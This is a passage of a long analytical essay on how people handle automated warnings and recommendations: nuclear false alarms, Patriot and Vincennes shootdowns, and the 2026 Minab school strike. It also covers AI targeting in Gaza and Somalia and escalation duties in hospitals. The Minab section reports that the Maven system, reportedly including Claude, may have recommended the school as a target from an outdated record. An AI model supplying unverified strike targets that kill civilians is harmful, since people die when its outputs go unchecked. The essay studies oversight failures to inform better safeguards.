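NORAD then changed the format of its line checks, began comparing outgoing messages with the original data and installed a display of what it was sending. SAC's duty officer had previously alerted the bombers on any indication of attack, but now, in most circumstances, had to compare NORAD's message with the direct sensor data first.

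Brown (1980) had defended the old rule in *False Missile Alerts*, arguing that SAC had to alert the bombers on any warning, however unlikely it later proved, because crews needed time to get them off the ground. If losing the bombers is 1,000 times as bad as starting their engines needlessly, SAC should ignore a warning only when it is more than 99.9 percent sure that the warning is false. A minor, reversible precaution is therefore sensible even when the officers strongly doubt the data.

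But repeated precautions cause other problems. Brown worried that false alarms might lead officers to ignore a real one, a form of alarm fatigue. Reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see American forces preparing and start preparing their own. A Pentagon official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good. Comparing two displays takes little time and would have prevented most of these problems in June 1980.

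The senators concluded that the United States had not come close to nuclear war, because people had correctly evaluated the false data. But in 1985 GAO told Congress that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The two judgments are partly compatible, since nobody prepared to launch missiles, but SAC acted on data that another display could have contradicted at once.

Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the controllers could have handled a real attack that began amid such false data. These incidents don't show whether they could, because none involved a real attack. An officer who dismissed every warning out of habit would have had the same perfect record as a highly skilled one.

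Later US rules still called for a second sensor. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes a 2011 instruction that may no longer be in force. For attacks on North America, it required detection by both infrared satellites and radar, and it tolerated little error. For shorter-range missiles aimed at troops overseas, it put speed first and accepted more false reports. In peacetime, operators issuing those regional warnings had to take two separate actions to release a report. A site commander could reduce this to one in a crisis, which saved time but removed a check when people were under the most pressure.

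### What Stanislav Petrov decided in 1983

The best-known Soviet false alarm occurred on the night of 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge at Serpukhov-15, the command centre for the Soviet early-warning satellites. A computer reported one missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more, but Petrov judged the alarm false.

*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), the most careful account, reports that the computer automatically sent the alarm to the next command post and that it apparently reached the General Staff in Moscow. Petrov reported up the same chain that he thought the alarm was false, so he both overrode the computer's assessment and escalated his doubt. His decision was less solitary than in popular accounts, which often say that he prevented a nuclear war by refusing to report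 an attack.

Petrov had no authority to launch missiles. His centre sent information to the headquarters of the early-warning army, which added its own assessment and passed it on to the air defence command. The General Staff could then contact the country's leaders. Even if the leaders believed the warning, they would first have issued a preliminary command, which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order. They would normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch.

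Petrov had several reasons to doubt the warning. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but the satellites' visual image did not confirm a launch. A surprise attack seemed unlikely even in that tense autumn, and Petrov thought a real one would involve far more missiles. The satellite system was also new, and false alarms were known to happen. Investigators reportedly concluded that its software had misread the satellite signal in difficult lighting.

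These grounds were weaker than those the American officers had. The image came from the same satellites as the alarm, so it was only a partly independent check. The argument from the number of missiles depended on an enemy attacking in the expected way. If an enemy had first fired a few missiles at Moscow's leaders, the same reasoning might have led an officer to dismiss a real attack as a false alarm.

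Podvig considers the danger "somewhat exaggerated". He finds no evidence that the General Staff was preparing to act, and thinks it would probably have recognised the false alarm without Petrov, though he accepts that Petrov's report contributed to the correct assessment. But because records are sparse and most of what is known comes from memoirs and interviews, including Petrov's own, the lack of evidence about the General Staff's thinking is only moderately reassuring. If Petrov had mistakenly confirmed the warning, his superiors might have been much more inclined to believe the computer.

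Other Soviet officers had dismissed false warnings. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran a training program that simulated a Chinese missile attack, to impress a visiting party official. He hadn't told his superiors, and the alarm reached the General Staff. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about thirty missile command centres an order to go on combat alert, and only one obeyed.

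Podvig thinks the poor reliability of Soviet warning systems helped, because operators learned to doubt them. Their doubt protected against false alarms but would also have made them more likely to dismiss a warning of a real attack. A system that rarely fails creates the opposite problem, because its operators get little practice at recognising a failure.

### Trusting a wrong computer and misreading a right one

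Missile-warning officers usually had other sensors to consult and several minutes to do so. Air-defence crews have often had fewer sensors and less time. Two American failures, involving the Patriot missile system and the cruiser USS Vincennes, show why a general instruction to trust computers either more or less would not help.

A Patriot crew shot down a returning British Tornado on 23 March 2003 after the system wrongly classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. A British Ministry of Defence board of inquiry found that the classification criteria covered missiles from around the world instead of those Iraq was likely to use. The aircraft's identification signal had probably failed. The crew, who trusted the classification, had trained to recognise generic threats but not false alarms. Their battery also lacked its normal communications equipment, which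 made it harder to consult anyone.

The board also found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting could have been fatal if the label had been right, because the missile would have been heading for the crew's own radar. But Iraq had few such missiles, and a rule that reflected this would have given more weight to the chance that the aircraft was friendly.

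On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The system had wrongly classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The crew reportedly received an order to ready their launchers, which was not an order to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

In a 2005 report on the Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, found that the system worked largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the computer had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. Dozens of batteries tracked the same aircraft, so there were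 many more chances for an error.

The board recommended better identification of friendly aircraft, better communication between units, and more operator control over firing. More control would require new software, displays and training, because an operator who can stop a launch still needs a reason to doubt the computer's label.

On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport also used by military aircraft. The crew had better data than they realised, but they decided that the plane was an F-14 fighter diving towards them. They fired two missiles and killed all 290 people on board.

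Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Navy's investigation. Recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system showed that the airliner climbed throughout and sent a civilian identification code. Some of the crew reported that it was descending, and an operator linked it to a military code, which probably came from another aircraft at the airport. Aegis recorded data that pointed to a civilian aircraft but left the identification to the crew, although Kahn and colleagues suggest that the system made the identification itself.

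Fogarty blamed stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data. Once the crew expected an attack, they interpreted new information to fit that expectation. One officer warned that the aircraft might be a commercial flight. The captain acknowledged the warning, but he had less than four minutes in all, and reports that the aircraft was descending seemed to support the decision to fire.

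The commander of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, had concluded that the aircraft was not a threat. He later regretted not pressing the Vincennes's crew to identify it again. The Vincennes had the more advanced system and the more senior captain, so he had reason to assume that its crew knew better. No norm required him to offer his assessment or anyone to ask for it.

The investigation led the navy to review its Aegis displays. The displays had shown altitude as a number on small screens, so operators had to compare one reading with the next to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. The navy also started a research programme on how teams make decisions under stress. A separate investigation by the International Civil Aviation Organization recommended closer coordination between warships and civilian air traffic controllers, because US ships in the Gulf could not listen to most civilian frequencies.

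More distrust of automation might have kept the Patriot crew from shooting down the Tornado, but it would have been useless or harmful on the Vincennes. Both crews needed a quick way to check the threat they believed they saw against evidence from outside their team. This could have been a direct link to headquarters for the Patriot crew and a plain indicator that the aircraft was climbing for the Vincennes crew.

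### Can added safeguards cause accidents?

The Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argued in a 1993 book on nuclear accidents that extra safeguards can create new dangers. One of his examples is a bomber that the US Strategic Air Command kept circling over Thule, a radar base in Greenland. If communications with the base failed, the crew could see whether an attack had destroyed it and report back. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed about seven miles from the runway with four hydrogen bombs on board. A crash into the base could have knocked out the radar and looked like the start of an attack.

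The false alarm of 3 June 1980 fits Sagan's argument even better. It came from messages that NORAD sent to make sure a real warning would get through. The threat assessment conference was another safeguard, and it led to an aircraft taking off after the officers had decided there was no threat.

Sagan also thinks that institutions learn too little from such events. As the National Security Archive summarises his view, officials blamed a cheap chip or a single mistake instead of admitting that the warning system was badly designed. He adds that the same false alarms could have been far more dangerous during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. The 1980 repairs only partly fit his criticism, because NORAD changed the message format and the checks as well as the chip, though only after a second alarm.

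Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, reached more hopeful conclusions. From the 1980s they studied organisations that did dangerous work with few serious accidents, such as air traffic control centres and navy aircraft carriers. These high-reliability organisations, as the researchers called them, trained constantly, used overlapping checks and encouraged staff to report small errors. On a carrier, even a junior sailor who sees a hazard on the deck can stop a landing.

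Later writers in this school call one of these habits "deference to expertise", which means letting the person who knows most about a problem make the decision, whatever their rank. That person may well override a computer, so the phrase doesn't mean deferring to AI. The habit reduces the authority gradient that may have kept the commander of the Sides quiet.

Redundant checks help less when they can fail for the same reason. If two independent checks each miss 1 percent of errors, 1 in 10,000 errors gets past both. If a tenth of each check's failures have a cause that disables both, that rises to about 1 in 930. Sagan stresses such shared causes, and adds that people take less care or accept more risk when they think a backup will protect them.

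Bruce Blair, a former US missile launch officer, saw that kind of risk-taking in nuclear strategy. By the late 1970s US planners had adopted an option to launch missiles while under attack, before enemy warheads landed. Blair thought this weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation that an attack was real. Better warning had made it possible to launch sooner, which removed some of the safety it provided.

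The Soviet Union kept more of that safeguard. Podvig argues that its decision not to rely on launching missiles before the first explosions was perhaps the most important protection against a false alarm. The policy would have meant losing many missiles in a real attack, but no duty officer's mistake had to be corrected within minutes.

The military cases support the high-reliability school on the value of direct sensor feeds and of letting well-informed officers speak up. They also support Sagan's warnings about safeguards that share a weak point or trigger further action by themselves. Requiring several approvals can also stop a mistaken attack, but it would not have prevented the bomber alerts of 1980, because SAC could order those alone. For any new safeguard, it is useful to ask what will happen when it gives a false signal.

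### What a clean record proves

Defenders of a safety system often point to the absence of disaster. A clean record does count as evidence, but statistics gives a limit on how much. Suppose a disaster has the same chance p in each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing none is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a record this clean would occur only 5 percent of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving gives:

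p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Sixty years without an accidental nuclear war therefore rule out only a risk above about 5 percent a year, at 95 percent confidence. If the risk were 5 percent a year, the chance of at least one such war in another sixty years would be about 95 percent. The true risk could be far lower, since 5 percent is an upper bound rather than an estimate. A clean record alone would have to last about 300 years to lower that bound to 1 percent a year.

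Treating every alarm as a separate trial does not get around this, because the annual bound depends on how long the record is, not on how many routine alarms it contains. From January 1979 to June 1980 there were 3,850 missile display conferences, and none led to a missile attack conference. That puts the upper bound on the chance of a mistaken missile attack conference at about 0.08 percent per display conference. With roughly 2,570 display conferences a year, that still allows two mistaken missile attack conferences a year.

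The evidence is even weaker at the higher level. None of the four threat assessments led to a missile attack conference. With so few trials, the exact formula is needed, and it gives an upper bound of 53 percent on the rate of wrongful escalation. This record is therefore compatible with a system that would wrongly take half of all threat assessments to the president.

These figures also assume that each trial is independent and has the same risk, which is doubtful for nuclear warning. Sixty mostly calm years are weak evidence of how officers would respond to a false alarm in a severe crisis. New software or a new launch policy can make older years less relevant. The record also has a selection effect, since a nuclear war might have left nobody to examine it.

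Near misses can reveal faults that people would overlook if they only counted disasters. The false alarms of 1980 exposed a bad message format, a missing display and an unsafe trigger for alerting bombers. NORAD could have looked for such faults earlier if it had recorded the two or three computer errors that it said happened each year.

Institutions that make thousands of decisions a year can collect evidence much faster. A hospital that checked 3,000 independent AI recommendations and found no serious error could put an upper bound of about 0.1 percent on the rate of serious errors. It would have to learn the outcome in every case, including those where nobody objected, because otherwise it could miss errors.

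## Why did warnings not stop the strike on the Minab school?

On the morning of 28 February 2026, in the opening hours of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab while children were in class. More than 150 people died, most of them children. US planners had listed the building as part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. An analyst had reportedly noticed the mistake in 2019, and the military's databases reportedly marked information on Iranian targets as out of date. The planners had weeks to check the listing, whereas Patriot crews sometimes have only seconds to check a doubtful label.

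The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most of what is known about the planning comes from officials who spoke anonymously to reporters. American responsibility is better established. A US official told NPR that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault (Michigan Public, 2026). In May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). The government has not formally accepted blame. President Trump has said a mistake or old intelligence was possible, but he has also suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments might be fake (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

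The number of deaths is also uncertain. A U.S. Senate letter (2026) from 25 senators repeats one set of press figures, and Cohen and Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* describes the Iranian state media toll differently. The two most detailed counts, from Minab's prosecutor and a UN fact-finding mission, differ by only one death.

| Source | Total deaths | Children |
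|---|---|---|
| Michigan Public, March | At least 165 | "Many" |
| U.S. Senate letter, July | At least 175 | About 120 |
| Iranian state media, in Cohen | 182 | 168 |
| Iranian state media, in Associated Press | 168 | Most |
| Minab's prosecutor, in Shalev | 156 | 120 |
| UN mission, in Shalev | 157 | 123 |

### How a school stayed on the target list

Xinhua's *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNN report, describes satellite images from 2013 that show the school and the base in the same compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. Images from December 2025 show people apparently playing in the schoolyard. The school also had a website or other online presence for years before the strike, according to Just Security.

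In 2019 an analyst noticed that the building seemed to have become a school and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report on what investigators found. Analysts reviewed the site several more times in later years, but nobody corrected the database. These reviews may have added little protection if each one started from the same wrong record.

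The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing faults in the system in 2020.

Another warning did reach commanders. CNN's sources said MIDB and MARS both showed alerts that planners had to update information on Iranian targets before using it. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the platform staff used to develop targets. Two of CNN's sources said senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency".

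According to the same account, Pentagon leaders were pressing for more targets as the war approached, so analysts started with missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that posed the most direct threat to US forces. When the war began, many lower-priority records remained unchecked, some of them ten years old. These details come from three unnamed people, and a defence official told CNN only that the investigation was continuing.

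The alerts reportedly concerned the age of the data, and no source claims that they identified the building as a school. If much of the Iranian target list carried the same alert, commanders could not have used it to tell which records were wrong. Alarm fatigue may also have made the alerts easier to ignore.

Checking mobile targets first was sensible, but it did not justify firing at unchecked buildings, since a building will usually still be there next week. If destroying an occupied school is 1,000 times as bad as hitting a naval building a few days late, then under the rule from the worked example, holding the strike is better whenever the chance of an error exceeds about 0.1 percent. Delay does more harm with some targets, such as a headquarters whose commanders will leave once the bombing starts. But even if destroying the school is only 100 times as bad as the delay, the threshold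 is about 1 percent, and few people would be 99 percent sure of a building's use from a ten-year-old record.

Planners could also have requested target vetting, an optional step in US doctrine that checks the intelligence behind a proposed target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone requested it before this strike. Just Security reports that Central Command officers created the coordinates from an outdated Defense Intelligence Agency label without checking it against current images.

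The laws of war are stricter than the doctrine. Attackers must take all feasible precautions to verify a target, and must suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence breached the duty to take precautions. The law does not prescribe a vetting procedure, but a commander who skips the doctrine's optional one must still verify the target another way.

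### Little feedback after the strike

Within a week of the strike, the first two stages of the military's standard damage assessment indicated that the US had hit the school, Cohen reports. Analysts normally examine all the relevant intelligence in a third stage, but nobody had ordered it by early July. A US official told CNN that an independent investigation was meant to replace this stage, but another source told CNN that both could have happened at once.

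The investigator, a general from outside Central Command, submitted findings in April. Central Command then let only a handful of officers see the interviews, according to CNN's sources, while other commanders were still launching strikes and could have learned from the mistakes. The US official said the delay was necessary because the failures went back years and involved several layers of the system. The inquiry was still unpublished in late October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

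CNN's sources also suggested a political reason for avoiding the third stage. A year earlier, the Defense Intelligence Agency had done the same kind of analysis of US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites and found less damage than Trump claimed. The agency's director later lost his job. If the sources are right, analysts had recent evidence that an unwelcome finding could end someone's career.

### What Maven contributed

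The Maven Smart System is software from the US company Palantir that combines intelligence and helps commanders plan strikes. It can rank targets and draft legal justifications for hitting them, according to Air Force Times. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, a large language model, was part of the system and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. Under US doctrine, commanders decide which targets to prioritise and strike. Harding (2026) reports in *AI at war in Iran* that Cooper has said a human always makes the final decision.

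US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). That is at least one every 86 seconds on average in the first day, though staff may have spent much longer on each target because they worked in parallel and had prepared many beforehand. If checking recent satellite images took ten minutes per target (an illustrative figure), 1,000 targets would take 167 hours of work, or one eight-hour shift for about 21 people. Proper verification takes longer, but even this quick check might have revealed the fence and the schoolyard.

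The military struggled to find qualified people for targeting jobs before the war. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do it. Software that produces more targets makes that shortage worse unless the military also hires more people to check them.

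Accounts of Maven's role in Minab differ. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that unnamed sources blamed people, and The Washington Post (2026) reported in March that the probable cause was an intelligence error. Lawfare argues that the problem lay in the Pentagon's practices, whether or not AI was involved. But according to EconoTimes, Bloomberg has reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target. In September, Bloomberg also reported on an unreleased review that cited overreliance on AI. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human made the final decision.

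These accounts are compatible. Maven may have recommended the building because the database listed it as a naval facility, and people may have approved it without checking. Anyone who treated the recommendation as independent support for the database would have counted the same wrong record twice, an error called correlation neglect. Outsiders cannot tell how much the recommendation influenced the people who approved the strike until the Pentagon releases its findings.

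Air Force Times also cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. This serious weakness probably does not explain the Minab strike, because the label was wrong before Maven used it. Better image recognition would have helped only if someone had used it to check the label.

The UN mission's findings, published in September, also suggest that the error came before the launch. The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or spillover from an attack on the nearby base. It found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and Lamerd. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, and US Central Command denied responsibility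 for the Lamerd strike.

### Who had to approve the strike

US policy requires human judgment over the use of force but does not specify how much. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". It covers weapons with autonomous functions, and does not set a minimum review time for targets suggested by planning software or list the evidence an approver must see. A commander could therefore make the final decision, as Cooper says commanders do, without knowing that the target record was ten years old. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, argues that the legal duty to verify targets should include checking that an AI system is accurate and reliable.

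Under another set of rules, the number of civilians a strike is likely to kill determines who may approve it. Staff estimate that number from the type of weapon, the building and the people they expect to be nearby. A commander may approve strikes up to a set limit, and those above it go to someone more senior. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the defence secretary had to approve any air strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. The New York Times reported that commanders proposed more than 50 such strikes and obtained approval for all of them. The requirement may still have discouraged commanders from proposing weaker strikes.

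This kind of rule also fails when the estimate depends on a wrong label. If staff believe a school is a naval facility, they will expect few civilian deaths and have no reason to escalate the case. Nobody has published the estimate for Minab, but the wrong label probably made the strike look easy to approve. A trigger based on the age of the intelligence would have caught the problem even if nobody suspected the building was a school.

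The military had also weakened a programme meant to find civilians before a strike. Its 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm added more detailed planning, maps of where civilians were and investigations after attacks. In March 2025 US newspapers reported that the Pentagon intended to close the offices that ran the plan, and an article on Newswav reports that Trump administration officials scrapped it. Critics of the plan said the military already followed the laws of war and that extra reviews made it less effective in battle. Nobody can know whether the lost staff would have checked this particular building, but a map of civilian sites around the base should have included the school next door.

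### Seconds per target in Gaza

Reporting on the war in Gaza describes a review that was too short to catch most errors. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published accounts of Lavender, a system that rated how likely people were to belong to armed groups, from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure the target was a man.

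At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours. The officers also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking that a target is male would catch the mistake when the person listed is a woman, but not when he is a man who shares a militant's name or uses a phone that once belonged to a militant.

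The officers said commanders had accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a single low-ranking militant. With a limit that high, very few strikes would need a senior commander's approval. The limit may therefore have mattered as much as the 20-second review.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently and that commanders weigh expected civilian harm before each strike. The military and the officers contradict each other on what Lavender does. Their accounts of how targets were reviewed can both be true, because the military described what analysts were supposed to do and the officers described what they did under pressure. Records of how long analysts spent on each target, and how often they rejected one, would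 settle much of the remaining disagreement.

### Did Maven reduce civilian deaths in Somalia?

Supporters of AI targeting argue that it can make strikes more accurate. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept, found no evidence that an early version of Maven had reduced harm to civilians in Somalia, where the US military introduced it in December 2017. That version used computer vision and was much simpler than the system in the Iran war.

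Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that Airwars recorded 64 alleged US strikes that killed at least 25 civilians in the two years before Maven arrived. In the next two years, it recorded 153 strikes and at least 79 civilian deaths. Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes, but deaths per strike also rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52.

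The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from roughly one in seven to more than one in five. There were so few strikes that a difference of that size would arise by chance about a quarter of the time if the underlying rate had stayed the same.

The rules for strikes also changed shortly before Maven arrived, when Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". This loosened a requirement for near certainty that no civilians would be harmed. Looser rules could explain both the extra strikes and the extra deaths per strike. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so researchers can't compare strikes with and without it under the same rules. The study gives good reason to doubt confident claims that Maven protected civilians, but it can't show that Maven caused more deaths.

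### What Central Command changed

In May, Cooper sent his commanders a memo about their duty to protect civilians, according to Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM leaders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026). The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* summarises a September Bloomberg report that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to the Maven software. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Staff also use more publicly available information, and Central Command has strengthened its procedures for updating planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

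These changes should make it easier to notice a school with a public website. But Maven still can't correct the official database, so someone has to act on each flag and enter the correction. The summary doesn't mention any rule that keeps a flagged target off the strike list until then.

The Minab strike involved two failures that need different fixes. The analyst's doubt in 2019 was correct, but the tool provided no way to send it to anyone who could remove the school from the list. In a July letter to the defence secretary, Senator Kaine (2026) asked what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target, and how the military reviews the target afterwards. A link between the two systems or the name of a person responsible for that record could have given the analyst a way to pass on the doubt.

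The warning about old data reached senior commanders, by CNN's account, but they could approve the targets anyway. Linking the analyst's note to the database would have given them a specific warning that the building was a school. That is harder to ignore than a general alert about old data, but commanders in a hurry could still have bypassed it.

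## Does a duty to escalate save hospital patients?

The analyst who noticed the school in Minab had no working way to reach anyone who could take it off the target list. Hospitals have spent more than thirty years building such a channel for staff who see a patient getting worse, and many require them to use it. AI-generated alerts are a recent addition, and most of the research concerns vital signs and simple scores that a nurse can add up by hand, so it is evidence about escalation norms rather than AI.

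Hospital patients often show warning signs for hours before their heart stops, with a median of about six hours (Maharaj, Raffaele and Wendon, 2015, *Rapid response systems*). A rapid response system is meant to use that time. Ward staff measure vital signs and must call a team with intensive care skills to the bedside if a reading passes a set threshold. Most systems also let staff call simply because they are worried. Liverpool Hospital in Sydney set up the first such team in 1989 (Difonzo, 2019, *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems*).

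### How a score becomes a call

The standard score in England is NEWS2, the second version of the National Early Warning Score, which the Royal College of Physicians published in 2017. It gives zero to three points for each of six signs, depending on how far the reading is from normal, and two more if the patient needs extra oxygen. If the total is 5 or 6, the nurse must get an urgent review from a doctor or similar clinician. A total of 7 or more calls for an emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills. The nurse must also tell the medical team if any single sign scores three points.

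Take an invented patient, a man of 68 who had bowel surgery two days ago and is developing an infection. Points are in brackets.

| Sign | 2 p.m. | 6 p.m. | 7 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 18 (0) | 22 (2) | 26 (3) |
| Oxygen saturation | 96% (0) | 95% (1) | 94% (1) |
| Extra oxygen | No (0) | No (0) | Yes (2) |
| Systolic blood pressure | 118 (0) | 108 (1) | 98 (2) |
| Pulse | 92 (1) | 104 (1) | 116 (2) |
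| Consciousness | Alert (0) | Alert (0) | Alert (0) |
| Temperature | 37.8°C (0) | 38.3°C (1) | 38.5°C (1) |
| Total | 1 | 6 | 11 |

At 2 p.m. the nurse only has to repeat the measurements within four to six hours. At 6 p.m. no single reading is alarming, but the readings together require an urgent review and hourly checks. At 7 p.m. the patient needs the emergency team.

Other hospitals would respond differently to the same readings. *Multi-Tiered Observation and Response Charts* (Flabouris, Nandal and colleagues, 2015) describes a chart at the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia that has staff assess each sign separately and sets three levels of response. Under its thresholds, a senior ward nurse would see this man at 6 p.m., and his own doctors and nurses would see him at 7 p.m. The emergency team would come only for readings such as a breathing rate above 30 or a blood pressure below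 90.

A score also depends on someone taking the measurements. Breathing rate is the sign that staff most often leave out, and in several of the studies Difonzo reviewed they recorded it only 14 to 17 percent of the time. If the nurse skipped it at 6 p.m., the man's total would be 4 instead of 6, and the duty to get an urgent review would not apply. Staff also miscalculate scores. In one study they did so for 19 percent of patients, and made more errors when the score was high.

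### How often staff do not call

Ede, Kent and colleagues (2024), in *Successfully initiating an escalation of care in acute ward settings*, cite estimates that staff fail to escalate in 10 to 50 percent of cases. Flabouris and colleagues cite a figure of about 22 percent from earlier research. Difonzo's review gives a range of 21 to 57 percent, but this includes late calls.

The estimates vary so much partly because researchers count different things. One of the studies behind the lower figures counted patients who later had a serious event, and staff had failed to respond to 23 percent of them before the event. Flabouris and colleagues counted every abnormal reading during the hospital stays of 206 patients. Staff made no call for 40 percent of the readings that required the emergency team, 65 percent of those that required the patient's own doctors, and 78 percent of those that required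 a senior nurse.

Those 206 patients had 3,440 abnormal readings, or about 17 each. The most common was an oxygen saturation between 90 and 94 percent, and staff ignored 88 percent of those that should have led to a call. Flabouris and colleagues suspect alarm fatigue. Many of the missed calls may have done no harm, because mildly abnormal signs predict a crisis poorly. But a nurse who ignores most mildly abnormal readings may find it easier to ignore a serious one.

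The chart allows staff to change the thresholds for a particular patient, which makes sense for someone with chronic lung disease, whose oxygen level is always low. But they did so for 31 percent of all abnormal readings and 42 percent of those serious enough for the emergency team. The standard thresholds may have fitted these patients badly, or staff may have been avoiding an inconvenient duty to escalate, but the records can't show which.

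Better monitoring does not by itself ensure that staff call for help. Difonzo describes a study in which wards with automated monitors recorded vital signs more completely than ordinary wards. Yet staff on the automated wards failed to call for help for 81 percent of the patients who met the criteria, compared with 53 percent on the ordinary wards. Part of the gap may come from incomplete records, since a ward that seldom measures breathing rate will record fewer reasons to call and so fewer failures to do so.

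Patients are more likely to die when staff call for help late. In one study, 62 percent of patients with a late call died within 30 days, compared with 42 percent of those with a prompt call. In another, 15 percent of patients with a late call died in hospital, compared with 8 percent. Delay probably causes some of the extra deaths, but staff may also be slower to call for help when a patient is already close to death. Of the 29 patients who died in the Adelaide study, 28 had an order not to attempt resuscitation.

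### Why staff hold back

In interviews, people give consistent reasons for not calling. O’Neill, Clyne and colleagues (2021), in *Why do healthcare professionals fail to escalate*, combined 18 studies with 599 participants, most of them nurses and doctors. Some feared that the team would tell them off for wasting its time, or that they would look stupid. Some had called before and been criticised, or nobody had come. Ward doctors had reprimanded nurses for bypassing them. Staff shortages left too little time to check patients, and some nurses did not want to disturb a team that seemed busy.

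Others were sure they could manage. They trusted their own judgment more than the score, or thought they knew their patient better than any visiting team would. Such confidence may explain more missed calls than fear does. In a study that Difonzo cites, bedside staff attributed 52 percent of missed calls to the belief that the situation was under control, while only 15 percent of nurses in a Canadian survey mentioned fear of criticism. The two studies asked different questions, and people may find it easier to admit to confidence than to fear. Still, training staff to speak up will not help if a nurse sees no need to call.

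Rank matters even when a hospital lets anyone call the team. In the Canadian survey, 76 percent of nurses said they would alert the responsible doctor first. In another survey, 62 percent of nurses named the doctor covering the ward as the main obstacle to calling. The healthcare assistants who take many of the measurements have even less power. Some told researchers they had reported a worsening patient to a senior colleague who did nothing, and then got the blame when the patient collapsed.

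A written duty can help here, because a nurse can point to the rule instead of defending a personal opinion. *Human factors in escalating acute ward care* (Ede, Petrinic and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 24 studies. In eight of them, a score made it easier to persuade a colleague, particularly one the caller did not know. But colleagues are less likely to believe a worried nurse when the score is low. In 16 of the studies, staff recognised deterioration from signs such as skin colour, tiredness or a change in personality, which the scores mostly leave out.

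These cases are common. In a 2024 study, Ede and colleagues watched staff at two English hospital trusts for 105 hours and recorded 151 escalations. Half were unrelated to the score, usually prompted by bleeding, infection or chest pain. The researchers also saw many calls in which a nurse had little concern about a patient but reported a high score because the rule required it. A doctor who receives several such calls in a shift may listen less carefully to the next one. O'Neill and colleagues quote a junior doctor who complained that some nurses phone anyone at all and then regard their job as done.

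### The MERIT trial

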